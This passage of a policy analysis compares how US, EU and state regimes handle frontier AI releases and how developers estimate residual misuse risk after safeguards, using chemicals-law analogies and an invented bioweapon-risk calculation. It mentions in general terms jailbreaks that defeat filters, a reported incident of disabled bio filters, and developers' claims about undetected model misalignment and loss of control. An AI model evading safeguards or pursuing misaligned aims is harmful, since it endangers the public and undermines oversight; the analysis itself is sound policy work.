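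The Illinois text also contains the only outright bar on deployment in these provisions. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. The duty applies to the company rather than to each model, so a developer with a current statement can release as many models as it likes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same start date for the statement, and 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit duties. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

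None of the three laws requires a developer to consult anyone about a particular model or wait for an answer. The laws have effects beyond the three states because developers sell the same models everywhere, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards the laws as a national standard in practice.

### Bills in Congress

Two proposals from 2026 would change this. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would sort developers into tiers with increasing duties. Under the July version, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency suspensions or restrictions to deal with an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers could face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). The sponsors revised the bill in November. The government could issue an emergency order on its own initiative, without a consultation trigger, but it would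 need a source of information about which models are dangerous.

Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Whether a model is "unsafe" presumably depends on how it behaves with its safeguards on, so the draft would make residual risk a ground for blocking a model under federal law, though not necessarily a trigger for review. It would also remove the state reports that currently show the public how developers assess that risk. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December.

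### How close each regime comes

| Regime | What brings a model in | What reaches a government by launch | Does the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Access to the model, if the developer volunteers it | No duty to |
| September accord | Nothing tied to a release | Nothing required | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | High capability, presumed above 10^25 operations | Early notice, then a model report or interim report | No |
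| California | More than 10^26 operations | A public report, but no filing about the release | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | No |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | A company disclosure statement and a public report | Only until the statement is on file |

The EU comes closest to a residual-risk trigger in what it requires developers to show. A signatory of the Code has to explain to a regulator, for each model, why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the regulator can act if the explanation is bad. But the EU does not require a pause before release. Developers also submit the same report whether they have a comfortable safety margin or barely convinced themselves that the risk was acceptable, so the Office has to read the reports to find the hard cases. A residual-risk trigger would flag some of these cases,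 but only those in which the developer admitted to doubt.

The executive order comes closest to pre-release consultation in its timing, because government staff can access the model before outsiders do. But developers don't have to take part, and the public can't tell whether reviewers examine safeguards. The state laws have a clear trigger and make some account of the residual risk public, though no official has to read it before the model is released.

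The EU and American systems would need different amendments to become consultation systems. The AI Office would need to receive the model report some weeks earlier, and a rule would have to delay the launch if the report shows a high remaining risk. The American framework already provides this lead time, but it would need a legal duty to submit, which the order expressly does not create, and a published test that takes safeguards into account.

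## Estimating the risk that remains after safeguards

A residual-risk trigger works only if the company can estimate the risk that its safeguards leave. For industrial chemicals, companies have a formula for this and usually have the laboratory data to put into it. AI developers also run many tests, but nobody has a formula for converting the results into a probability of harm.

### The formula for chemicals

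A company that assesses a chemical under REACH compares the amount that will reach people with the amount that scientists think is safe. EBRC's *Industrial Chemicals*, a consultancy's guide for companies, calls the result the risk characterisation ratio:

Risk characterisation ratio = expected exposure ÷ level thought safe

The exposure level thought safe is called the "derived no-effect level" for people and the "predicted no-effect concentration" for the environment. Control counts as adequate if the ratio of exposure to this level is below 1.

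In a hypothetical example, the highest concentration of a metal-cleaning solvent that did no harm in rat studies was 50 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Toxicologists divide this by a safety factor, say 25, because people may be more sensitive than rats and because workers breathe the solvent for years. The level thought safe is therefore 2 milligrams. Workers at an open bench would breathe 5 milligrams, so the ratio of their exposure to that level is 2.5. An extraction hood that removes 80% of the vapour reduces their exposure to 1 milligram and the ratio to 0.5.

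The ratio of 0.5 estimates residual risk because it includes the hood's effect. REACH's *Annex I General provisions for assessing substances and preparing chemical safety reports* (2007) requires the comparison to take account of the safeguards that the company uses or recommends. *Risk characterisation*, from the French research agency CNRS, explains that the assessor assumes those safeguards are in place. If the workers switch the hood off because it is noisy, their real ratio returns to 2.5, but the file still shows 0.5.

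The calculation uses data on toxicity and exposure. Toxicity studies at several doses show how harm rises with exposure, and ECHA's *Characterisation of dose/concentration-response for human health* (2010) gives the method for deriving a safe level from them. The company must also measure or model exposure, which depends on the amount of solvent, the hours of use, and how well the hood works. It repeats the comparison for each exposed group of people and each part of the environment, and separately assesses dangers such as fire and explosion.

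Even this method leaves the company some discretion. EBRC notes that if the first ratio is above 1, the company can often lower it by using less cautious assumptions or a more realistic exposure model. If a simple model gives 1.4 and a better one gives 0.8, the company may then treat the solvent as safe, although the workers' actual exposure hasn't changed. This is legitimate, since simple models are designed to overestimate exposure. But a company has a much stronger reason to recheck a ratio of 1.4 than one of 0.8, so it is more likely to find errors that overstate the risk than errors that understate it.

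The formula also fails for some substances, including certain chemicals that cause cancer, because scientists cannot establish a harmless dose. ECHA covers these in a separate practical guide. The assessor has to estimate how much harm a given exposure would do and decide whether that harm is small enough. Assessors of AI misuse face a similar problem, but they have far less data.

### How developers make the estimate

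Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer first tests the model's capabilities, for example with expert-level questions about laboratory work, and compares its answers with those of specialists. Testers give the model extra tools and computing time because an attacker might do the same. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that the company sets "alert thresholds" for its tests to flag a model before it reaches the dangerous level.

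A model that answers hard questions may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Developers run uplift studies to measure how much a model improves people's performance. Researchers might give 100 science graduates the internet and another 100 the internet plus the model, and set both groups the same laboratory task. If 10 people in the first group succeed and 30 in the second, the model has tripled the success rate. The researchers can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills and must guess how well the results apply to making weapons.

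The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is sensible because, if each model were compared with the previous one, every step could look small while the total help to a novice kept growing.

Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They called for benchmarks that follow the structure of the whole task, since a model's score on isolated questions doesn't show whether it can guide someone through every step.

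The developer then tests its safeguards by having its red team try to get dangerous answers past the filters. It may also offer outsiders a reward for doing so through a bug bounty programme. If testers make 300 varied attempts and all of them fail, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of similar attempts would succeed. That estimate may not hold for an attacker who uses a method no tester thought of. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the goal of making the company's red team better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants together, which suggests that outsiders still find some that the company misses.

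Finally, someone has to combine the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on each. It then "assesses residual risk" and advises senior management on whether to release the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The reports inform this judgement but do not determine it. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing.

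### What developers state about the remaining risk

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all commit to assessing risk after safeguards, but they express the result differently.

| Developer | What it assesses | Form of the finding | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Residual risk in each category of severe harm | Within "acceptable levels" or not, with a written justification | Before deployment |
| Anthropic | "Remaining absolute risk" from each threat, and overall risk | A rating in words, such as "low", with supporting arguments | Every three to six months, plus an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
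| Google | Residual risk of models that reach a listed capability level | At an "acceptable level" or not | Before external deployment, and before some internal uses |

None of the three frameworks sets a numerical limit on the remaining risk or commits the company to publishing a probability of harm. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But its published risk tiers describe what a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Once a model reaches one of the highest capability levels, Google requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its planned use.

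Anthropic comes closest to publishing a residual-risk estimate. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the argument on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, into numbered claims. One is that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment existed, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Readers can see which claims the conclusion depends on and dispute them one at a time, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done.

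But verbal estimates of likelihood are hard to combine, because each phrase can reasonably mean a range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 55%, the chance is more than 2%, over five times as high.

The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. This was cautious, but a regulator could not tell from the new rating whether the estimated risk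 had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

The companies also use different baselines. Anthropic commits to stating the absolute risk from its models, even when competitors' models pose similar risks. Google can consider what other public models already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with few safeguards, the risk added by Google's release is probably low under its framework. The two companies could therefore reach different findings about identical models, and a consultation rule would have to specify which baseline applies.

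OpenAI does not deploy a model if it judges the residual risk to be above acceptable levels, and Google's framework works in much the same way. Every model released under these frameworks therefore has an acceptable residual risk in the developer's own judgment. A law that required consultation only when the developer found the risk unacceptable would cover none of these releases. The trigger would have to be set below the developer's own limit, or depend on how uncertain the developer's finding is.

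### An invented example

A made-up case shows how much can depend on one assumption. Its figures are simpler than any a developer would face.

Each year 200 people seriously attempt to cause a mass-casualty attack. Without the model, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. With the model and no safeguards, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. A successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths each year is the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the deaths per success:

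- Without the model: 200 × 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 20
- With the model and no safeguards: 200 × 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 200

The model's added inherent risk is the difference, 180 expected deaths a year. This is an average over many years. In most years nobody would succeed, and about once every five or six years an extra attack would kill 1,000 people.

The developer now adds filters, account checks and monitoring, and its tests indicate that these remove 99% of the added risk. The residual risk is 1% of the 180 expected deaths a year, or 1.8.

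That figure assumes that the safeguards always work as they did in the tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that they all fail together, perhaps because someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats every filter. In that case the full 180 returns:

(95% × 1.8) + (5% × 180) = 1.71 + 9 = about 10.7

The estimated residual risk is now six times as high, although the model and the test results have not changed. If a law required consultation above 10 expected deaths a year, this developer would have to consult the regulator. A developer that put the chance of joint failure at 4% would estimate 8.9 deaths a year and could release the model without consulting. The estimate reaches 10 when the chance of joint failure is about 4.6%, and no test that developers now run can distinguish 4% from 5%.

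The example also shows which safeguards are worth improving. If the developer improved its filters to stop 99.9% of the danger when working, the total would fall only from 10.7 to about 9.2. Halving the chance of joint failure would bring it down to about 6.3. Most of the remaining risk comes from the rare year in which all the safeguards fail, so a backup that works independently of the filters would reduce risk more than a better filter would. A developer that reported only its 99% success rate would leave out the chance of joint failure, which has the largest effect on the total.

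### Why the estimates are weaker for AI

Nobody can look up the numbers in that example. A toxicologist can expose groups of rats to five concentrations of a solvent and plot the harm at each. No equivalent curve links a model's score on a biology test to the number of people killed, because the harm depends on a chain of events that researchers can't ethically carry out in full. They can measure parts of the chain, such as whether a novice completes a harmless laboratory task, but they have to guess at the rest.

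Even the number of people who would attempt misuse is largely unknown. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some people do try. But the report covers only selected notable cases, and the company can count only the attempts it notices. Anthropic might miss someone who splits a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions.

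Real-world experience would be slow to correct the estimate. In the invented example, the higher figure of 10.7 expected deaths a year means the model would contribute to an extra attack about once in 93 years. Ten years without such an attack would therefore be likely whether the true figure was 10.7 or 1.8. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that aviation regulators can set limits on the probability of catastrophic failure because they have empirical data and understand well how aircraft fail. The forum, an industry body, regards the lack of such a history for AI as one of the main obstacles to setting similar limits there.

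A safeguard can become less effective as attackers adapt to it, whereas an extraction hood that captured 80% of solvent vapour last month will probably capture about 80% next month. A person whose request a filter blocks can rephrase it, try another account, or search for a method that worked for someone else. Once one person shares a working jailbreak, others no longer have to find their own. Google warns that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the developer put into assessing them, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative.

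An estimate of the remaining risk depends on whether safeguards fail together, which has already happened in practice. If three filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests and fail for unrelated reasons, only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same trick defeats all of them, the figure is one in ten. Testing each filter separately gives the same results in both cases, so the developer has to look for causes that could disable several safeguards at once.

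Anthropic found such a cause in its own systems in 2026. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chatted with its models to provide feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, so the logs could not reveal that the blocking had failed. Contractor vetting, a third safeguard, was also weak because many of the outside vendors responsible for it did not screen people adequately.

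Little harm seems to have followed. Anthropic used one of its models to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The damage to the risk estimate was greater, because Anthropic had published its first risk report in February, while the filters were off, without considering these platforms. It has since corrected its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it has not found. A regulator could not have spotted the error by reading the February report.

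Developers can make safeguards less likely to fail together. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI redesigned its research networks so that breaking into one part would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal systems (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). This helps with failures engineers can foresee, but nobody had foreseen the one involving the contractor platforms.

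A model can also be more capable than tests showed. OpenAI treats a one-off capability test result as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting methods may later get more out of the same model. Its assessment of a model called Astra changed in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its cybersecurity scale. By 1 September, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra did meet that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

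OpenAI made that discovery before release, when it could still strengthen the safeguards. A developer that learns the same thing afterwards has already given people access. In the invented example, suppose users find a technique that raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The added inherent risk rises from 180 to 380, and the residual risk from 10.7 to about 22.6, even with the same safeguards and the same 5% chance of joint failure. Users of a solvent cannot make it more toxic by sharing techniques online, although its toxicity is sometimes worse than the first studies suggested.

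### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Because of these difficulties, most developers rely on capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies it compared. The Frontier Model Forum considers them a compromise between limits on compute and limits on risk. A tester can check whether a model can find unknown flaws in a well-defended system without estimating how many criminals will use the model or how often its filters will fail.

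A capability threshold can still be based on an estimate of risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company start with a limit on risk and work out which model abilities would push risk above it, much as US nuclear regulators use risk limits to set safety measures. In the invented example, a model without safeguards would add 10 expected deaths a year if it raised each attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. Experts could then identify the laboratory skills that would help an attacker this much, and testers could check for those skills. The threshold still depends on uncertain numbers, but the developer no longer has to argue about them in the weeks before a release, when it has most to gain from a low estimate.

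The main objection to capability thresholds is that they leave out safeguards. A developer that spends a year making its safeguards less likely to fail together gets the same result from a capability test as one that does nothing. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system. A risk threshold would account for safeguards and leave the developer free to choose them. Koessler and colleagues see it as an advantage that risk thresholds avoid locking in premature safety measures.

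Capability thresholds also sort models less well as the technology advances. Once ordinary new models can all do what the threshold describes, the regulator is back to reviewing every release. The developer can raise the threshold, but that takes judgement too. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic believes its models may provide significant help but don't meet the new test. A law tied to Anthropic's own threshold would have narrowed when the company changed the wording.

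Anthropic has also moved away from fixed links between capabilities and safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company's original policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level and promised a pause if the company couldn't provide them. The current version still lists capability thresholds, but recommends that developers who reach them make a strong argument that the remaining risk is low. This is more flexible, but it again relies on developers' estimates of that risk, which capability thresholds were supposed to avoid.

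A consultation rule could use both a capability threshold and an estimate of residual risk. The threshold would determine which developers have to file an estimate, so that optimism about safeguards would not hide a dangerous model from the regulator. The estimate would then determine which of them have to wait for the regulator's answer. The law could require a range instead of a single figure, so that small differences in assumptions matter less. In the invented example, a chance of joint failure between 1% and 10% gives a residual risk between about 3.6 and 19.6 expected deaths a year. The line at 10 deaths falls inside that range, so the developer would have to consult even if its best guess for the chance of joint failure was 4%.

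## The standard for calling remaining risk too high

A developer needs a standard to judge whether its estimate of residual risk is acceptable or high enough to require consulting a regulator. The developer in the invented example put its model's added risk at about 10.7 deaths a year from biological attacks, with a plausible range of 3.6 to 19.6.

Chemicals law and the EU's Code of Practice offer four standards, which can give different answers about the same release. Two more assumptions show how. The first is that the model's skill in biology also speeds up drug research, which should save 100 lives a year. The second is that if the developer gave only vetted laboratories access to the biology features, the research would still save 95 lives a year, and the added risk would fall to 1 death a year.

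### Unreasonable risk

Until 2016, the TSCA standard of unreasonable risk meant weighing a chemical's dangers against its usefulness. The U.S. Code (2013) used the phrase for new chemicals without requiring the EPA to ignore costs, and the EPA interpreted it as requiring a balance. For chemicals already on the market, the Act required the agency to consider each substance's benefits, the available substitutes and the economic effects, and to choose the least burdensome measure that would work.

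Those requirements helped defeat the agency's best-known ban. The EPA prohibited most asbestos products in 1989, and a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court held that the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. It also objected that the bans on some products would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives.

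In 2016, Congress added the words "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors" to the standard, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 53*. The EPA must now ignore costs when it decides whether a new chemical's risk is unreasonable and how tightly an order must limit the chemical.

Under the old test, a regulator would weigh the 100 lives the AI model saves against its 10.7 expected deaths, and would probably allow the release. The new test excludes the 100 lives because a benefit is a nonrisk factor. The regulator considers only whether 10.7 expected deaths a year is an unreasonable risk, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for deciding that.

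The Act is clearer about what happens when evidence is thin. Section 5, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, provides for three findings. To find that a chemical "presents" an unreasonable risk, the EPA needs evidence that the danger is real, and it must then restrict or ban the chemical. It can find that a chemical "may present" such a risk if the danger is merely plausible and there is too little information to evaluate it. The company can then start only under an order that limits how it makes or uses the chemical. The EPA must also issue an order if the company will make the chemical in large quantities and many people may come into contact with it. A company can start without an order only if the agency finds the chemical "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk.

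Missing evidence counts against the developer when the standard is that a model "may present" an unreasonable risk. A regulator who couldn't tell whether the model's safeguards had a 1% or a 10% chance of failing together would find that it may present such a risk. The regulator could then restrict the model's biology features to vetted laboratories until the developer produced better evidence. If a model had hundreds of millions of users, the regulator might need to issue an order because of its reach alone.

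Chemical companies complain that the line between a "may present" finding and a "not likely to present" finding is unclear. Engler (2026), testifying to the Senate for an industry coalition in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, said this ambiguity had caused significant problems in EPA reviews. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would make it harder for the EPA to find that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, by requiring it to show that the risk is "more likely than not" to occur. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the draft applies the same qualifier to the "may present" finding.

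That wording could prevent a regulator from acting on rare disasters if it were copied into an AI law. The invented model has about a 1% chance of contributing to an extra attack in any year, so a regulator that had to show an attack was more likely than not could never restrict the model. A court might interpret the wording to require only that the evidence for an unreasonable risk outweigh the evidence against it, but a legislature that wants this interpretation should state it in the law.

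The draft would also limit reviews to the uses that the company lists in its notice. The EPA must currently consider uses it can reasonably foresee, whether or not the company intends them. A similar limit on AI reviews could exclude misuse, such as a terrorist getting help from a jailbroken model, because few AI developers would list that as an intended use.

### Adequate control

REACH has a narrower test for its most hazardous substances. Under Article 60(2), the European Commission must authorise a use if the applicant shows adequate control, meaning that exposure stays below the level thought safe. The applicant does not have to show that the use is valuable, and a safer alternative does not prevent authorisation.

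Rolls-Royce obtained the first REACH authorisation this way in 2014. To make aircraft engine fan blades, it used DEHP, a plasticiser that can harm fertility and unborn children, in a coating that stops parts of the metal from bonding. The Commission accepted that the risk was adequately controlled and allowed the use until 2022, subject to review.

This route is not available for substances with no known safe level, and the AI model resembles such a substance. Each extra user slightly raises the chance that at least one user is planning an attack, and nobody knows of a level of public access at which that chance is zero.

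A legislature could still set a limit, for example 10 expected deaths a year, and compare estimates with it as toxicologists do. The model would narrowly fail, with a ratio of 1.07. But toxicologists try to find the exposure at which harm begins, whereas the legislature would be choosing how many deaths to accept. It would need to defend that choice in public, and the ratio would not justify it, however official it looked.

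### Benefits that outweigh the risk

An applicant that cannot show adequate control can use Article 60(4), which requires it to show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative substance or technology exists. In judging alternatives, the Commission considers whether they would reduce the overall risk and whether they are technically and economically feasible for the applicant.

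In 2016 the Commission used this route to authorise DCC Maastricht, a Dutch company, to supply two lead chromate pigments, which can cause cancer, for uses such as industrial paints and road markings. The Commission allowed the uses only where customers needed the pigments' performance, and asked those customers for information on alternatives. Sweden challenged the authorisation in court, arguing that safer pigments were already available. The EU's General Court annulled it in 2019 because the Commission had granted it without resolving the doubts about alternatives, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2021. The applicant has the burden of proof, so the Commission must refuse authorisation if real doubts remain.

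The AI model easily passes the first half of this test, with 100 lives saved against 10.7 expected deaths. It probably fails the second half, because the version for vetted laboratories is a better alternative. The open release saves five more lives a year than that version but is expected to cause nearly ten more deaths. The developer could reply that the restricted version is not economically feasible because it would lose most of its customers. The regulator would then have to decide how much lost revenue makes an alternative unsuitable.

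The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on frontier models, contains a test much like the first half of Article 60(4). It defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough mitigation to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The definition has no condition about alternatives, so the open release would pass.

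This test also allows a very dangerous model to pass if its benefits are large enough. If a regulator valued a life at $10 million, a model with benefits of $20 billion a year could cause up to 2,000 additional expected deaths a year and still pass. A developer has an incentive to forecast large benefits, and its forecast may be no more reliable than its estimate of misuse.

### Criteria the developer sets in advance

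The EU's Code of Practice leaves much of the standard to the developer. A developer that signs it must explain in its safety framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the main risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, the developer defines risk tiers. These must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though they can also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

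For biological weapons, the lowest tier might be a model that answers textbook questions, the next a model that helps a trained biologist solve problems, and the highest a model that can guide a beginner through the whole process. The developer has to explain how it will use the tiers to judge a model and why this will keep the risk acceptable. METR (2025) published an example framework, based mainly on the Code, with sample wording and placeholders for developers to fill in.

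The Code also requires a safety margin. The developer must allow for the possibility that its tests missed some abilities, that the model will become more capable after testing, or that users will get around the safeguards. The developer must choose a margin appropriate to the risk, but the Code does not specify its size.

Suppose the developer has set its limit at 20 expected deaths a year. If its margin requires the whole plausible range to fall below the limit, the model just passes, because the top of the range is 19.6. If the margin requires the best estimate to be no more than half the limit, the model fails, because the best estimate is 10.7. A developer could defend either margin as cautious.

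A developer that sets its criteria early can still choose a lenient threshold, and two developers with equally dangerous models can choose different ones. The AI Office can challenge a developer's reasoning, but the Code sets no common numerical threshold for it to apply.

A consultation rule could use the safety margin. Under the Code, a model whose risk is below the developer's limit but inside the margin does not pass, so the developer must add safeguards or hold it back. A law could instead let the developer consult the regulator about such a model, which would put the trigger below the developer's own limit.

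### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

American laws and bills mostly use the figures in California's SB 53, which are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that all the US bills it compared used thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion. The EU's approach is broader and includes infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm.

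The American figures are low by the standards of disaster planning. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the UK's National Risk Register classifies an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. A low threshold is reasonable for a consultation trigger, since crossing it leads to a review and not necessarily a ban.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill with similar figures, under which a federal judge would decide whether to stop a release. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths would apparently be fine. The same complaint could be made about any numerical threshold, wherever it is set.

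Another problem is that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count harm from each incident separately. A model that helped forty poisoners kill ten people each would contribute to 400 deaths without causing a catastrophe under either definition. The invented example's measure, expected deaths a year, would include all 400.

Anthropic's draft also limits the causes of harm that count. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report, lists a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and an AI system going beyond human control. According to the report, the government could block a model only if it "imminently" risked harm on this scale. TechSpot described a different condition, that a model "could" cause that much harm. TechSpot's version would cover many more models, because many capable models could contribute to 50 deaths by some route but few would do so imminently.

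Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) had used different wording in June. One option would let an agency seek fines or restrictions if an assessment found that a model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with its safeguards. This is a residual-risk standard, but a developer cannot tell from "significant" whether a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 is too high.

### A tolerable probability

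These texts define how bad an event must be but describe its likelihood only in words. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, proposed a numerical limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical plant, it proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

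| Text | Harm severe enough to count | How likely it must be |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The same | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Anthropic's June framework | Much as in SB 53 | "Significant", for an agency to act |
| Anthropic's October draft | More than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Imminently", according to Bloomberg |
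| HSE proposal | 50 or more deaths | More than 1 in 5,000 a year |

The hypothetical model has about a 1 in 93 chance each year of contributing to an extra attack that kills 1,000 people, which is more than fifty times HSE's limit. Even if the safeguards always worked as well as they did in the tests, the chance would be about 1 in 560, nine times the limit.

A limit on each person's risk gives a very different result. The EPA often compares cancer risks with benchmarks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million over a lifetime. If all the model's victims were American, 10.7 deaths a year would give each American a lifetime risk of about 1 in 400,000, which is within that range. The risk looks small because the calculation spreads it over about 340 million people. A law on frontier models should probably limit the chance of a disaster, since a limit on individual risk could permit attacks that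 kill thousands.

HSE's figure can't be applied directly to AI, because a regulator would have to decide what corresponds to one chemical plant. If it allowed each of twenty models a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of contributing to a disaster, the total chance would be about 1 in 250. Numerical proposals for AI are still mostly illustrative, like the 0.01% in Koessler and colleagues' example. Numbers would make disagreements visible, but the estimates behind them are weak, and stating them as numbers could make them seem more reliable than they are.

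### What experts said about setting the line

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford white paper, reports a survey of 166 experts conducted in autumn 2024. Participants rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). They firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (an average of −1.43) and mildly rejected thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). They favoured panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

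The participants were neutral on having governments set the outer limits and companies set individual thresholds (−0.03), which is roughly the EU's arrangement. Their doubts about companies probably came partly from concern about conflicts of interest, since they strongly agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

They agreed much less about how to choose a tolerable level of risk. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis received mild support, averaging about 0.6. Inferring a limit from the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, received none (an average of −0.02).

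Participants did support having an upper line, above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), and a lower line, below which it needs no further reduction (0.91). Between the lines, a company would have to add safeguards unless their cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). British safety regulators have long used this approach, which they call reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". If a law put the lines at 1 and 20 expected deaths a year, the invented model would fall between them. Its developer would have to restrict the biology features to vetted laboratories unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit of avoiding roughly ten deaths a year.

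The survey supports consultation more than automatic bans. Participants were evenly balanced on whether crossing a risk threshold should strictly prevent deployment (0.00), mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. But they strongly agreed that it should lead the company to examine the system further before release (1.49). A law could require consultation at the lower line, where a mistaken estimate would delay release by some weeks, and prohibit release only at the upper one.

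The survey is suggestive at best. Most of the invited experts came from an OECD network, only 116 participants finished, and the answers predate the government reviews that began in 2026. Schuett and colleagues also did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI.

### Marginal and absolute risk

All of these standards need a baseline, and Anthropic and Google use different ones. A law could count a model's absolute risk, or only its marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to that from models already available. If a rival had published an open-weight model with the same biology skills and no effective safeguards, the invented model's absolute risk could still be 10.7 expected deaths a year while its marginal risk was close to zero.

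The case for using marginal risk is that it avoids pointless bans. Blocking the invented model would save few lives if attackers could download the rival's model instead. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could handicap careful developers when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. But a developer that discounts its risks because of a rival should discount its benefits too. If attackers can switch to the rival's model, many drug researchers can too, so most of the 100 lives saved would no longer count in favour of the release.

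The main objection to a marginal standard is what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a law lets each new model add up to 2 expected deaths a year to the existing total. After ten releases, the total could have risen by 20 even if every developer obeyed the law. An absolute limit of 10 on the combined risk would stop the sixth release. A marginal standard also lets the least careful developer set the baseline for everyone else, since one reckless release makes the next look safe by comparison.

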